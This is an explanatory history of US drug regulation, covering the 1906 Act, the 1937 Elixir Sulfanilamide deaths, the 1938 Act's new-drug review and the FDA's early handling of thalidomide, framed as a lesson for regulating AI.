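# Strengthening an existing agency after disaster: the FDA after Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide, and what it suggests for AI

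## What could the federal government do about a dangerous drug before 1938?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the United States agency that decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. Congress gave it that power in two steps, each after a drug disaster. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children, and in 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Later the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies outside the United States, and in 1962 Congress also required proof that new drugs work.

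After both disasters, Congress chose agency strengthening, which means giving new legal powers to an existing regulator. The alternative is agency creation, which means setting up a new regulator by law, either as an independent body or inside a department. Legislators who want to regulate advanced artificial intelligence have the same choice.

Until 1938 the FDA worked under a 1906 law that gave it no authority over a drug before it went on sale and little afterward.

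### The Food and Drugs Act of 1906

President Theodore Roosevelt signed the *Federal Food and Drugs Act* on 30 June 1906. Swann (1998), a historian at the FDA, counts nearly 100 food and drug bills in Congress from 1879 to 1906. Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, attribute the delay to conflict among interest groups, including producers who each wanted a law that would hurt a rival's product. They argue that a majority came together only because of Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about the meat-packing industry, and a series of magazine exposés.

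The Act made it a crime to ship an adulterated or misbranded drug from one state to another. A drug sold under a name listed in one of the two standard reference books of medicines was adulterated if it differed from the book's standard of strength, quality or purity, unless the maker printed its own standard on the bottle. A drug was also adulterated if it fell below the strength or purity its seller claimed. A drug was misbranded if it was an imitation, if its label was false or misleading "in any particular", or if the label omitted the quantity of any of eleven listed substances it contained, among them alcohol, morphine, heroin and cocaine.

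Both offences concerned dishonesty, so selling a pure poison with a truthful label was neither. Congress was stricter about food. It banned added poisons that might make food injurious to health, and harmful ingredients in confectionery, but did not do the same for medicines. *Pure Food and Drugs*, from the National Library of Medicine, describes one result, the "soothing syrups" that parents gave to crying babies, which contained morphine, heroin or opium and left babies addicted. The 1906 law required only that the maker declare the narcotic and the dose.

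When officials found a violation, they had two remedies. They could ask a federal court to seize and condemn the goods, which the court could then order destroyed, sold, or returned to an owner who posted a bond. They could also seek a prosecution. Shipping an illegal drug carried a fine of up to $200 for a first offence, and a fine of up to $300, up to a year in prison, or both for a later one. A shopkeeper who held a written guaranty from the supplier was immune from prosecution. Officials could not get an injunction, a court order to stop a violation. Swann lists injunctions among the tools Congress added in 1938.

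### Cure claims and the problem of intent

The usual problem with patent medicines, the branded remedies that companies advertised directly to the public, was false promises of a cure. Officials at first treated these promises as misbranding, but the Missouri seller of "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer" contested this. The treatment was a set of tablets and tonics whose labels included the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act".

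In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the Supreme Court assumed that the labels were false or at least misleading but still ruled for Johnson. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, read the misbranding clause as banning false statements about what a product is, but not about what it will do. He argued that the specific examples in the clause all concerned identity. A shipper could also be guilty without conscious fraud, and Holmes thought Congress would naturally punish an innocent mistake about contents but was unlikely to punish "mistaken praise". Congress had also left it to the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry to determine whether a product was misbranded, and the bureau's chemists could judge ingredients but hardly medical effects.

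The government had argued that false cure-alls were the great evil of the patent-medicine trade, and that the misbranding clause would barely affect the trade unless it covered them. Three justices dissented. The government was surely right about the practical consequences, but Holmes's remark about the chemists also had some force, since judging whether a medicine works takes different expertise from analysing its contents.

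Congress responded in August 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which extended misbranding to any "false and fraudulent" statement about a drug's curative effect. The maker of Eckman's Alterative, a two-dollar tonic sold as a cure for tuberculosis, attacked the amendment as an attempt to police opinion. In *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States* (1916), the Supreme Court upheld it, reasoning that Congress had deliberately left honest differences of medical opinion alone. The government therefore had to prove "actual intent to deceive", although a court could infer intent from the circumstances. This requirement answered the constitutional objection but made the amendment hard to use, because a seller could escape liability by sincerely believing in a worthless remedy or by convincing a court that he did.

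The FDA's history *80 Years of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) describes Banbar, which its maker sold as an alternative to insulin, then the only useful drug for diabetes. Government lawyers showed in court that Banbar had no effect and rebutted the maker's evidence that it did, but they lost because they had not shown that the maker intended to defraud.

The amendment was of some use. Swann notes that seizures of adulterated and misbranded drugs rose through the 1920s and 1930s despite such defeats. But one win was not always enough. The government took action against one gonorrhoea remedy, Pabst's Okay Specific, 23 times between 1917 and 1934.

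The Act covered packages and labels but not advertising, so a seller could also move false claims from the label to advertisements. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, an address on the law that replaced the Act in 1938, describes the case of Crazy Water Crystals, a laxative salt. After at least 13 unsuccessful court appearances, its proprietor reduced the label to a bare description and advertised the crystals on the radio as a remedy for arthritis, high blood pressure and kidney trouble.

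The Act did not cover medical devices either, because it defined a drug as a substance or mixture of substances. The FDA had to work with the postal service to get device sellers prosecuted for mail fraud. Cosmetics were also outside the Act, including Lash Lure, an eyelash dye that could cause blindness. The Act did cover Radithor, a radium tonic that killed a well-known businessman, but Radithor complied with it because the label accurately called it radioactive water.

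### Dinitrophenol

The diet drug dinitrophenol shows several of these gaps. French factories mixed this industrial chemical into explosives during the First World War. It makes the body's cells burn fuel and lose the energy as heat. Parascandola's *Dinitrophenol and Bioenergetics* traces how it went from explosives to medicine. In 1933, researchers at Stanford University reported that daily doses of 3 to 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight kept patients' metabolic rate about 40 percent above its starting level. The patients lost weight without dieting. The researchers warned that physicians should use the drug only as an experiment, on carefully selected patients under close observation.

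A little more than a year later, the same group estimated that at least 100,000 Americans had taken dinitrophenol. Investigators from the FDA and the American Medical Association found at least twenty patent medicines that contained the drug or a closely related compound, often without listing it on the label. The margin for error was small. In rats, the dose that killed half the animals was only 1.7 times the dose that caused a fever of 2°C. One physician who took too much was, in *Newsweek*'s phrase, "literally cooked to death". Other deaths followed, and in 1935 doctors reported cataracts in women who had taken the drug to lose weight.

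Dinitrophenol could lawfully be sold for weight loss because it might not count as a drug under the 1906 Act. The Act defined drugs as the medicines in the reference books and anything else meant to cure, mitigate or prevent disease, and it was doubtful whether obesity was a disease. A product that promised only a slimmer figure could count as a cosmetic. Dinitrophenol was also not among the eleven substances that a label had to disclose. Even where a product plainly was a drug, the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, could publish warnings but complained in 1933 that he had no power to keep a dangerous one from the general public.

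The FDA sometimes caught sellers who made false claims on their labels, but a seller who printed no such claims had little to fear. In 1936 the agency took action against a brand called Slim, whose label described the tablets as a safe aid to weight reduction. The manufacturer did not appear in court and lost 26 bottles. In another false-labeling case, which the agency reported in 1938, the fine was $50 for a diet product made with the related chemical dinitrocresol.

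After the 1938 Act passed in June, Campbell announced that the FDA would prosecute over dinitrophenol products whatever warnings they carried, and his inspectors found no more of them on sale. The law was only part of the reason. Colman writes in *Dinitrophenol and obesity* that mainstream physicians gave the drug up on their own once they saw the harm. But regulators could not stop the patent-medicine sellers without the Act.

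### Who has to prove what

The 1906 Act relied on after-the-fact enforcement, meaning the government could act against a product, by seizure or prosecution, only once it was on sale. Under premarket review, a government agency examines a product before anyone may sell it. The two approaches differ in timing, but the difference in the burden of proof probably matters more.

Under the 1906 Act, the government had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt in a prosecution, and to a lower standard in a seizure, which was a civil action. If nobody had studied a drug, the government had no evidence to use, and the drug stayed on the market. Under premarket review, the firm has to produce the evidence, and a lack of evidence counts against the firm. This gives firms more reason to test their drugs. A seller in 1930 had no legal duty to test a medicine, and one who had never tested it was harder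 to convict of lying about it.

The Biologics Control Act of 1902 already required a federal licence before sale for treatments of biological origin. Congress passed it after a batch of diphtheria antitoxin contaminated with tetanus killed thirteen children in St. Louis and nine more died in similar circumstances in Camden, New Jersey. The Act gave the licensing to the forerunner of the National Institutes of Health. Congress did not extend the requirement to ordinary drugs when it regulated them in 1906.

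### The agency and its money

The FDA began as a chemistry laboratory in the Department of Agriculture. According to Swann, its chemists started investigating adulterated farm goods in 1867, and Harvey Wiley, who became chief chemist in 1883, turned that research into a campaign for a federal law. Congress passed the law in 1906 and assigned its enforcement to Wiley's office, by then called the Bureau of Chemistry. The 1906 Act therefore also strengthened an existing agency, though that agency had been a scientific bureau with little experience of enforcement. In 1927 Congress separated the research from the regulation, and the regulators became the Food, Drug, and Insecticide Administration. The agency took its present name in 1930.

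*The Administration of the Federal Food and Drugs Act*, which Hayes and Ruff first presented in 1933, describes a small organisation with three districts and 17 inspection stations. It enforced six statutes, including one on tea and one on insecticides, and the food and drug industries it regulated produced goods worth an estimated $20 billion. An inspector had to collect each sample in a way that proved the goods had crossed a state line. At least six officials then reviewed the file before a prosecution reached court, where Department of Justice lawyers argued the case.

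The agency also answered to the Secretary of Agriculture, who had to consider the interests of farmers and food companies. In 1930 the FDA's chief objected to a bill that would have let makers of jam and jelly use corn sugar without saying so on the label. The bill died in committee, but that December the Secretary gave much the same permission for food in general, simply by announcing it. A department's other interests influence a regulator inside it, even if the regulator is given more powers.

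A small budget also limited enforcement. Congress appropriated $685,460 for enforcing the Act in 1909 and less than that in every year from 1911 to 1922, despite inflation during the First World War. By 1931 the figure was $1,315,865, or under seven cents for every $1,000 of goods the two industries produced. Officials estimated that testing every interstate shipment of just flour and butter would use the whole sum. So each year they picked the products and firms that seemed most likely to cause widespread harm, and they usually only warned first offenders. Prosecutions rose when the budget grew in 1932, and the chief attributed the increase to the extra money.

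An agency needs both a statute that permits it to act and an appropriation that pays for its inspectors, chemists and lawyers. Congress can grant one without the other, and it can fund enforcement one law at a time. Its 1937 appropriation for the Department of Agriculture, for example, set aside $130,798 just for the Alaska game law. With more money, Campbell could have made more seizures like that of Slim, but he needed a different statute to make dinitrophenol illegal. Early in 1933, Rexford Tugwell, the new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, gave him permission to start drafting one.

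## How did Elixir Sulfanilamide lead to safety review before sale?

Tugwell's permission led to a bill within a few months, but Congress had not passed it or any later version by the autumn of 1937. The 1906 Act was still in force when a Tennessee company began shipping a medicine whose main ingredient was poisonous.

### The elixir

Sulfanilamide was the first of the sulfa drugs, a new class of medicines that could cure bacterial infections. No one held a patent on it, and by 1937 several American firms were selling it, mostly as tablets, capsules or powder. Sales grew faster than research on the drug's toxicity, according to *Sulfanilamide and the Food Drug and Cosmetic Act*, an account from the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy. Medical journals printed warnings. In the summer of 1937 the FDA surveyed the manufacturers and outlined some rules for sulfanilamide. It had not put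 them into effect by the autumn, and the danger in any case came from a solvent rather than the drug itself.

*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how a toxic solvent got into the medicine. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted sulfanilamide in liquid form. Harold Watkins, the firm's chief chemist, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, an industrial chemical related to antifreeze. The firm's control laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody checked whether it was toxic, although studies in medical journals had already linked diethylene glycol to kidney damage. Massengill named the product Elixir Sulfanilamide and sent out 633 shipments, starting in early September.

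Many of the patients were children with sore throats. Those poisoned by the elixir stopped passing urine as their kidneys failed, and they had severe abdominal pain, vomiting and convulsions. The illness lasted one to three weeks, and doctors had no antidote.

On 11 October, physicians in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the American Medical Association (AMA), the doctors' professional body. The AMA had a laboratory and a council that evaluated medicines, but manufacturers did not have to submit anything to the council, and it had not accepted Massengill's elixir. The AMA wired Massengill to ask what the elixir contained, identified diethylene glycol as the poison, and warned the public through newspapers and radio.

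The laboratory also tested the elixir on animals. *The Elixir Sulfanilamide-Massengill* (1937), an editorial in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, summarises the work. The chemists gave rats, rabbits and dogs pure diethylene glycol, pure sulfanilamide, Massengill's own product, or an imitation mixed from pure ingredients in about the same proportions. The imitation helped them tell whether the recipe itself was poisonous or the batch had been contaminated. About 72 percent of the elixir was diethylene glycol, and the laboratory concluded that the diethylene glycol had killed the patients and that sulfanilamide had played no appreciable part.

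Samuel Massengill, who owned the firm, said he did not feel any responsibility and insisted that "there was no error in the manufacture of the product". He was probably right about the manufacture, since his staff had followed the recipe. Watkins, the firm's chemist, killed himself.

### The recall

The FDA learned of the deaths from a New York physician on 14 October. One of its inspectors confirmed that eight children and one adult had died, and other inspectors went to the firm's headquarters and branch offices. Massengill had already telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, but had not told them that it could kill. The FDA insisted on a second round of telegrams that included this warning.

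The agency then put almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists on the search, and state and local health officials joined them. They used records to trace the elixir from the firm to its distributors, drugstores and patients. At one establishment they went through 20,000 sales slips. They also questioned the firm's 200 salesmen, one of whom handed over his distribution list only after Texas authorities had jailed him. They often could not trace the elixir beyond the drugstore, because druggists had sold it to strangers without a prescription or had recorded only "Betty Jane, 9 months old".

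Some people who had handled the elixir also hid what they knew. A druggist in Georgia said he had sold 6 ounces from a one-gallon shipment to a customer who was unharmed. But when the gallon got back to Bristol, it was 12 ounces short. The inspector in Georgia asked around town and found two more buyers, both of whom had died. A doctor in South Carolina said none of his patients had died, when four had. One was a mill worker whose family had followed local custom and left his medicine bottle on his grave, where an inspector found it.

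Massengill had made and distributed 240 gallons, and Ballentine reports that 234 gallons and 1 pint were recovered. The other 47 pints, about 2.4 percent of the total, caused all the deaths. Some accounts put the recovered amount at 228 gallons, which would leave 96 pints missing. EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* dates that figure to the end of October, so it is most likely an interim count.

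An article from the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), an advocacy group, repeats an estimate that the full 240 gallons might have killed as many as 4,000 people. Scaling up the actual toll gives a similar figure, since 105 deaths from 47 pints is 2.2 deaths a pint, or roughly 4,300 for the whole stock. Both figures assume that doctors would have kept prescribing the elixir as their patients died, so they are better read as upper limits. ACSH also argues that the FDA has taken too much credit for limiting the deaths. The AMA did receive the first reports, and its laboratory identified the poison, but it had no inspectors to collect the bottles.

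### How many people died

Most histories give either 105 or 107 deaths. Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, counts 105 patients who died from taking the elixir as a treatment. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* divides the same total into 71 adults and 34 children, which contradicts the common claim that most victims were children.

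The two extra deaths in the higher count are probably doubtful cases. The patients were already ill, some seriously, and doctors could not always tell whether the infection or the medicine had killed them. Blanchard's *Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoning due to addition of diethylene glycol*, a private tally drawn from newspapers and local research, gives ranges for several states, such as 9 to 11 deaths in Alabama and 7 to 9 in Texas, because some cases were only possible or probable. The total, which was 71 on 6 November 1937, also rose as reports came in.

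### Why the case rested on one word

The FDA had no legal power to order a recall, and it could not seize a product just because it was an untested poison. The label did not mention the solvent, diethylene glycol, but the 1906 Act did not include it among the substances that labels had to declare.

The product's name gave the agency legal grounds to act. In pharmacy, an elixir is a solution that contains alcohol, and Massengill's contained none, so the product was misbranded. The government made 25 seizures on this charge. If Massengill had called the same liquid a "solution", the FDA could not have charged it with any violation, and the search would have depended on the goodwill of the firm and its customers. Campbell complained at the time that he had to proceed on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding".

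Massengill later pleaded guilty to 174 counts of adulteration and misbranding, according to EBSCO. The maximum fine for a first offence was $200, so if the court treated every count as a first offence, it could have fined the firm at most $34,800.

### The bills of 1933 to 1937

Tugwell had moved quickly in 1933. According to FDA Consumer's *1938--The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981), Campbell spoke to him one morning and heard that afternoon that President Franklin Roosevelt had agreed to a revision of the law.

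The fullest account of what followed is *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* by Cavers, one of three outside lawyers who drafted the first bill with officials of the FDA and the Department of Agriculture between March and June 1933. He calls himself a biased judge, but he is candid about his own side's mistakes. Tugwell sponsored the work and settled the main policy questions but did none of the drafting. The group's task was to improve the law within the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations and the courts punished them. Cavers thought a licensing system would have protected consumers better, but Congress would not have accepted one, and he doubted that anyone yet knew how to run one for all foods, drugs and cosmetics.

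Even so, the bill went far beyond the 1906 Act. It covered cosmetics, medical devices and advertising. It treated a drug as adulterated if it was dangerous when used as the label directed. A label would also count as false if it contradicted the general agreement of medical opinion, so the government would no longer have to prove that the seller intended to deceive. Makers of medicines outside the standard reference books would have to print the formula on the label.

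The chairmen of the two agriculture committees declined to introduce the bill. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician and former New York City health commissioner, introduced it on 12 June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it. He spent the next five years revising it.

| Bill | Introduced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1944, the "Tugwell bill" | June 1933 | Hearings in December 1933, then a rewrite |
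| S. 2000 | January 1934 | Copeland replaced it after many amendments |
| S. 2800 | Early 1934 | The Senate discussed it for an hour in May and did not vote |
| S. 5, first version | January 1935 | The Senate passed it in May 1935 and the House in June 1936, but the House rejected the final compromise |
| S. 5, second version | January 1937 | The Senate passed it in March 1937, and it then waited in a House committee |

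The makers of patent medicines led the opposition to the bill. They told the public that it would take away the right to "self-medication", and one magazine article suggested that people might need a prescription for aspirin. They objected to printing their formulas, which they regarded as property. They also fought a clause requiring labels to state when a drug only relieved symptoms, because they feared that customers would think such drugs were worthless.

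The medicine makers particularly disliked multiple seizures. When the FDA thought a product dangerous or grossly fraudulent, it seized stocks in many places at once, and a firm that wanted to defend the product had to do so in many courts, often far from home. In April 1935 Senator Josiah Bailey of North Carolina, where the Vick Chemical Company had its business, persuaded the Senate by 44 votes to 29 to allow only one seizure at a time for misbranding. To make more, the FDA would have had to show a court that the misbranding made the product imminently dangerous. Two years later the FDA relied on 25 seizures for misbranding to recover the elixir. The elixir was so clearly dangerous that Bailey's exception would probably have covered it, but the FDA would first have had to convince a court while people were still taking the drug.

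Other industries also objected. Newspapers and magazines feared losing advertising revenue. They also opposed official quality grades for food, because shoppers might have learned to rely on the grade instead of the advertised brand. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, were alarmed when Tugwell cut the permitted residue in the spring of 1933. Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace soon relaxed the limit, but the growers spent the next five years trying to give courts the power to overrule the department's experts on such questions.

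According to Cavers, this coalition was so strong because most of the firms were small or medium-sized and spread across the country, which put some in nearly every House member's district. No region was unaffected by the regulation, so none could supply easy votes for it. He also blames his own group for not showing industry a draft before introducing the bill, which created a suspicion that never went away.

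Support for the bill was thin by comparison. Consumers' Research, the most militant consumer organisation, repeatedly criticised it as too weak. It also demanded Copeland's removal as chairman of the hearings because he gave health talks on radio programmes that advertised yeast. The AMA was lukewarm about the bill. National women's organisations did the most to rally the public. Roosevelt sent Congress one message in favour of the bill, in March 1935, but never made it a priority. A law barred the FDA from spending public money to lobby Congress, so the agency assembled an exhibition of harmful and fraudulent products that it could not easily act against under the 1906 Act. A columnist named the exhibition the "Chamber of Horrors". The press mostly ignored the subject. By Cavers's count, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance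 in the Senate galleries.

The opponents tried to weaken the bill rather than kill it. They expected some law to pass, and because they depended on public goodwill, they did not want customers to conclude that they could not survive regulation. Copeland, a conciliator by temperament, gave way on many points. By June 1936 both houses had passed a version of S. 5, but they disagreed over whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police advertising, and the House voted down a compromise 190 to 70.

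The second S. 5 was still in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce when the first patients died in Tulsa. Cavers thinks the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had already passed this bill or the stronger one of 1933. Those bills would have given the FDA a sounder reason to seize the elixir, namely that it was dangerous when taken as directed. But they relied on enforcement after the fact, so Massengill could still have shipped the product without first testing it or submitting it to the government.

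### Wallace's report and the new-drug section

On 16 November 1937 the Senate asked the Department of Agriculture for a full account of the deaths, and the House made a similar request. Wallace replied that month with a report on the poisoning and the recall, and ended it with four requests. He wanted the government to license new drugs, so that firms could not sell them generally until experiments and clinical tests had shown they were safe. He asked for a ban on drugs that are dangerous when taken as the manufacturer directs. He also wanted labels to carry directions for use and warnings against likely misuse, and to disclose a medicine's full composition, which would end secret remedies.

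The last three requests resembled provisions that Copeland's bills had contained at some point. Licensing was new, and it was the only one of the four that could have stopped the elixir before anyone took it.

Copeland introduced a separate bill for this purpose, S. 3073, in the short session of Congress that autumn. It would have forbidden firms to ship any drug "not generally recognized as safe" unless they held a notice from the Secretary of Agriculture that the drug was not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a similar but more detailed bill in the House. The Senate passed Copeland's bill without debate on 5 May 1938, but the House committee added Chapman's to S. 5 with minor changes, and it became section 505 of the new Act. The important difference was that section 505 let a firm sell a drug if the government did not respond, while Copeland's bill would have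 made the firm wait until the government answered.

Firms had resisted label requirements and seizures for five years, but they do not seem to have strongly opposed premarket review of new drugs. In the last dispute, which was about apples, the House committee added a clause that would have let any of more than 80 federal district courts stop a regulation from taking effect nationwide. Wallace wrote that it would be better to keep the 1906 Act than to pass S. 5 with this clause. The House passed the bill with the clause anyway on 1 June 1938, seven months after the poisonings. Negotiators from the two houses then softened the clause and left advertising to the Federal Trade Commission. The House gave its final agreement on 13 June, Copeland died four days later, and Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June. Historians disagree about how far the deaths caused the law to pass, but the deaths plainly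 led Congress to include section 505.

### What counted as a new drug

Section 505 of U.S. Congress' *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) forbade anyone to ship a "new drug" between states unless an application for it was in effect. This section applied from the day of signing, while most of the Act took effect a year later. The rule's reach depended on the definition of a new drug, which had two parts.

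A drug was new if qualified experts did not generally recognise a drug of its composition as safe for the uses on its label. A familiar ingredient in an untried solvent could therefore be a new drug, and so could an old medicine whose label suggested a new use or a larger dose. Good test results alone did not exempt a drug from review, because even a drug that investigations had convinced the experts was safe remained new until people had used it to a material extent or for a material time outside those investigations.

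The definition of a new drug included a grandfather clause, which exempts products already on sale from a new requirement. A drug was not new if it had been subject to the 1906 Act at any time before the new law passed and its label had made the same statements about its use. Read literally, this exempted Elixir Sulfanilamide, which had been on sale in 1937. The FDA could have stopped Massengill from selling it again only under another section, which made a drug misbranded if it was dangerous to health when taken as the label suggested. That section also took effect at once, and it was the one that applied most directly to older hazards such as dinitrophenol.

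Section 505 also did not cover drugs that experts generally recognised as safe and that had been in wide use, drugs that never crossed a state line, or medical devices, which the Act defined separately. The Act did not require a firm to ask the government whether its product was new. A manufacturer could decide for itself that experts recognised a drug as safe and start selling it. The FDA then had to find the product and prove in court that the manufacturer was wrong. Where a drug's status was debatable, the government could therefore still end up enforcing the law only after sales had begun.

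### What a firm had to submit

To sell a new drug, a firm filed what became known as a new drug application, the file of evidence that the FDA reviews before sale. In 1938 it had to contain:

- full reports of the investigations made to show whether the drug was safe;
- a full list of its components;
- a full statement of its composition;
- a description of the methods, facilities and controls used to make and pack it;
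- samples, if the Secretary of Agriculture asked for them;
- specimens of the proposed label.

The Act spoke throughout of the Secretary, but the FDA did the work.

The Secretary could refuse an application on any of four grounds: the firm had not done adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable"; the tests showed that the drug was unsafe, or failed to show that it was safe; the manufacturing was too poor to preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity; or the Secretary had too little information to decide.

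Massengill could hardly have got the elixir through this review. The company had no safety tests to report, which was reason enough for refusal, and the list of components would have shown an FDA scientist that the elixir contained diethylene glycol. Ballentine notes that a few simple animal experiments, or a check of the existing literature, would have revealed the danger.

All four grounds concerned safety and manufacturing, so the Secretary could not refuse a harmless drug for being ineffective. The Act still dealt with worthless drugs through the rules on misbranding, but it made those rules easier to enforce. It dropped the requirement to prove fraud, so a seller like the maker of Banbar could no longer win by convincing a court that he believed in his remedy. It also treated a label as misleading if it left out important facts, including the consequences of using the product.

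Wallace's other requests had mixed success. The Act required adequate directions and warnings, and it banned drugs that were dangerous when taken as directed. Congress only partly met his request on secret remedies. Labels had to name the active ingredients and give the quantities of certain listed substances, but most medicines dispensed on prescription were exempt even from this. A solvent is not usually an active ingredient, so the label of another elixir might still have omitted diethylene glycol. The FDA would have known about the solvent from the application, but a doctor might not have.

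### Hearings, appeals and testing

Before refusing an application, the Secretary had to notify the firm and offer it a hearing. If the Secretary then refused, the firm had 60 days to appeal to a federal district court. The court had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact if the record gave them enough support, rather than decide the science afresh. The refusal stayed in force during the appeal unless the court ordered otherwise. The apple growers had tried to avoid this kind of deference on pesticide limits.

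Violating section 505 was a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The maximums rose to three years and $10,000 for a repeat offence or an intent to defraud. Courts could also stop shipments. They had to order any condemned new drug destroyed, whereas the owner of a misbranded product could sometimes recover and relabel it. Firms could not tell customers that an application was in effect, so they could not advertise the government's review as an endorsement.

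Under this rule, a firm needed evidence from patients to support its application, but it could not ship the drug to the physicians who would produce that evidence until the application was in effect. Congress solved this with an investigational exemption, which let firms ship an unapproved drug if it was intended solely for investigation by experts with the training and experience to judge its safety. The Act left all other conditions to the Secretary's regulations. It did not itself require firms to notify the government before testing a drug on people, or require anyone to tell the patients that the drug was experimental.

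### Automatic effectiveness

An application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the Secretary acted first. If he needed more time, he could postpone that date by written notice to as late as 180 days after filing. An application filed on 1 January would take effect on 2 March, or by 30 June if postponed. To keep the drug off the market for longer, the Secretary had to notify the firm, offer a hearing, make a finding on one of the four grounds and issue an order, all before the application took effect.

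Under this system, called automatic effectiveness, the firm may sell a drug after a set time unless the government objects. Under affirmative approval, which Copeland's separate bill contained and Congress adopted in 1962, the firm may not sell until the government approves the drug. Both systems require the firm to produce the evidence, and both treat weak evidence as a reason to refuse. The systems differ when the government does nothing. If an application sits unread because the one qualified reviewer is ill or Congress has cut the budget, the firm waits and loses sales under affirmative approval, whereas under automatic effectiveness patients receive a drug that no official has examined.

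The deadline had advantages. An agency that can block a product by not responding does not have to give reasons, and the firm has no decision to appeal. Under the 1938 Act, the Secretary could block a drug only by making a finding that a court could review. The deadline also limited how much a slow or timid agency could hold back a useful medicine.

The deadline was dangerous because the burden of proof changed once it passed. Before an application took effect, the Secretary could refuse it for lack of information. Afterwards, he could suspend it only if it contained a false statement of an important fact, or if clinical experience or new kinds of tests showed that the drug was unsafe. Inadequate original tests were not sufficient grounds, so if a reviewer found on the sixty-first day that an application did not show the drug was safe, the drug stayed on sale until someone could show that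 it did harm.

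## How did the 1938 review work, and why was thalidomide never approved in the United States?

The 1938 Act gave the FDA sixty days to object to a new drug. According to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, firms submitted over 6,000 applications in the first nine years and 13,000 by 1962. That averages more than 500 a year, and in 1960 the agency had only about a dozen doctors to read them.

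### The reviewers and the deadline

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA on 1 August 1960 as a medical officer, a doctor who reviewed applications. In *Autobiographical Reflections*, Kelsey recalls that twelve or thirteen medical officers did this work, a number of them half-time. *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, from the Washington public broadcaster WETA, puts the staff at seven full-time and four part-time reviewers. At that lower figure, each full-time reviewer would have received about one new application a week. The government paid doctors far less than they could earn elsewhere, and many disliked desk work, so the FDA relied on young physicians who worked half days while they set up their practices. Others left for drug firms, which needed the same skills.

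A different specialist examined each of the three parts of an application, and any one of these reviewers could hold up a drug. A chemist checked what the drug contained, how the firm kept it pure, and whether it was stable. A pharmacologist reviewed the animal studies, which usually included a test to find the dose that killed half of a group of animals, and longer studies of the damage repeated doses did. The medical officer read the reports from doctors who had given the drug to patients. In 1960 the pharmacologists worked in another bureau and building, and Kelsey writes that the reviewers "were not much of a team".

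Reviewers could also keep a drug off the market more easily than by the Act's formal refusal, which required a hearing and an order. Within the sixty days, they could write to the firm that its application was incomplete and list the faults. The firm then had to send more material, and the reviewers had another sixty days to examine it. This could go on well past the Act's 180-day limit, and the FDA never had to make a finding that a court could review. The main restraint was a convention that reviewers raise all their objections together. Kelsey says it was not "sporting" to save one for the last day of the next round.

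A letter declaring an application incomplete reduced the danger of letting applications take effect automatically, but reviewers had to remember to send it. The office reminded them on the fifty-ninth day because it feared that someone would forget and a drug would go on sale by default. Kelsey had heard that this had happened once.

### Effectiveness under a safety law

The FDA could refuse a drug only on grounds of safety or manufacturing, but it already took some account of whether drugs worked. Junod explains in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that officials kept out many worthless products for cancer, diabetes and other serious diseases by ruling them "unsafe". A worthless drug is dangerous if patients take it in place of a treatment they need to survive, as diabetics did when they took Banbar instead of insulin. This reasoning is harder to apply to a harmless pill for a minor complaint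 such as poor sleep, which may only waste the patient's money and leave the complaint untreated.

Firms often submitted evidence that was too poor to show either safety or effectiveness. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later recalled that a company physician would leave samples with a local doctor, who would write back something like "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." Junod also cites an expert's 1951 estimate that 45 percent of clinical trials had no control group, meaning patients who did not get the new drug and could be compared with those who did. Some of the work Kelsey saw in her first months shocked her.

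### The thalidomide application

Thalidomide is a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal put on sale in 1957. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that by the late 1950s it was on the market in 46 countries and sold almost as well as aspirin. Doctors prescribed it for sleeplessness, anxiety and morning sickness. If a woman took it early in pregnancy, it could stop her baby's arms and legs from growing (a defect called phocomelia) and damage the heart, ears and other organs.

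The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati, which many accounts call Richardson-Merrell, applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States as Kevadon. Kelsey's supervisors gave her the file because she was new and they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. She believed it was her second application.

All three reviewers found faults. The chemist, Lee Geismar, found gaps in the information on the drug's composition and strength. She had trained in Germany and also noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations of the German studies, though Kelsey was not sure they mattered. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, thought the animal results looked good, since animals could swallow large doses without ill effects. But they absorbed the drug poorly, and he was concerned that it might be more dangerous to a person who absorbed more of it. Time's August 1962 article *The Thalidomide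 Disaster* reports that Kelsey was also puzzled because this sleeping pill did not put animals to sleep.

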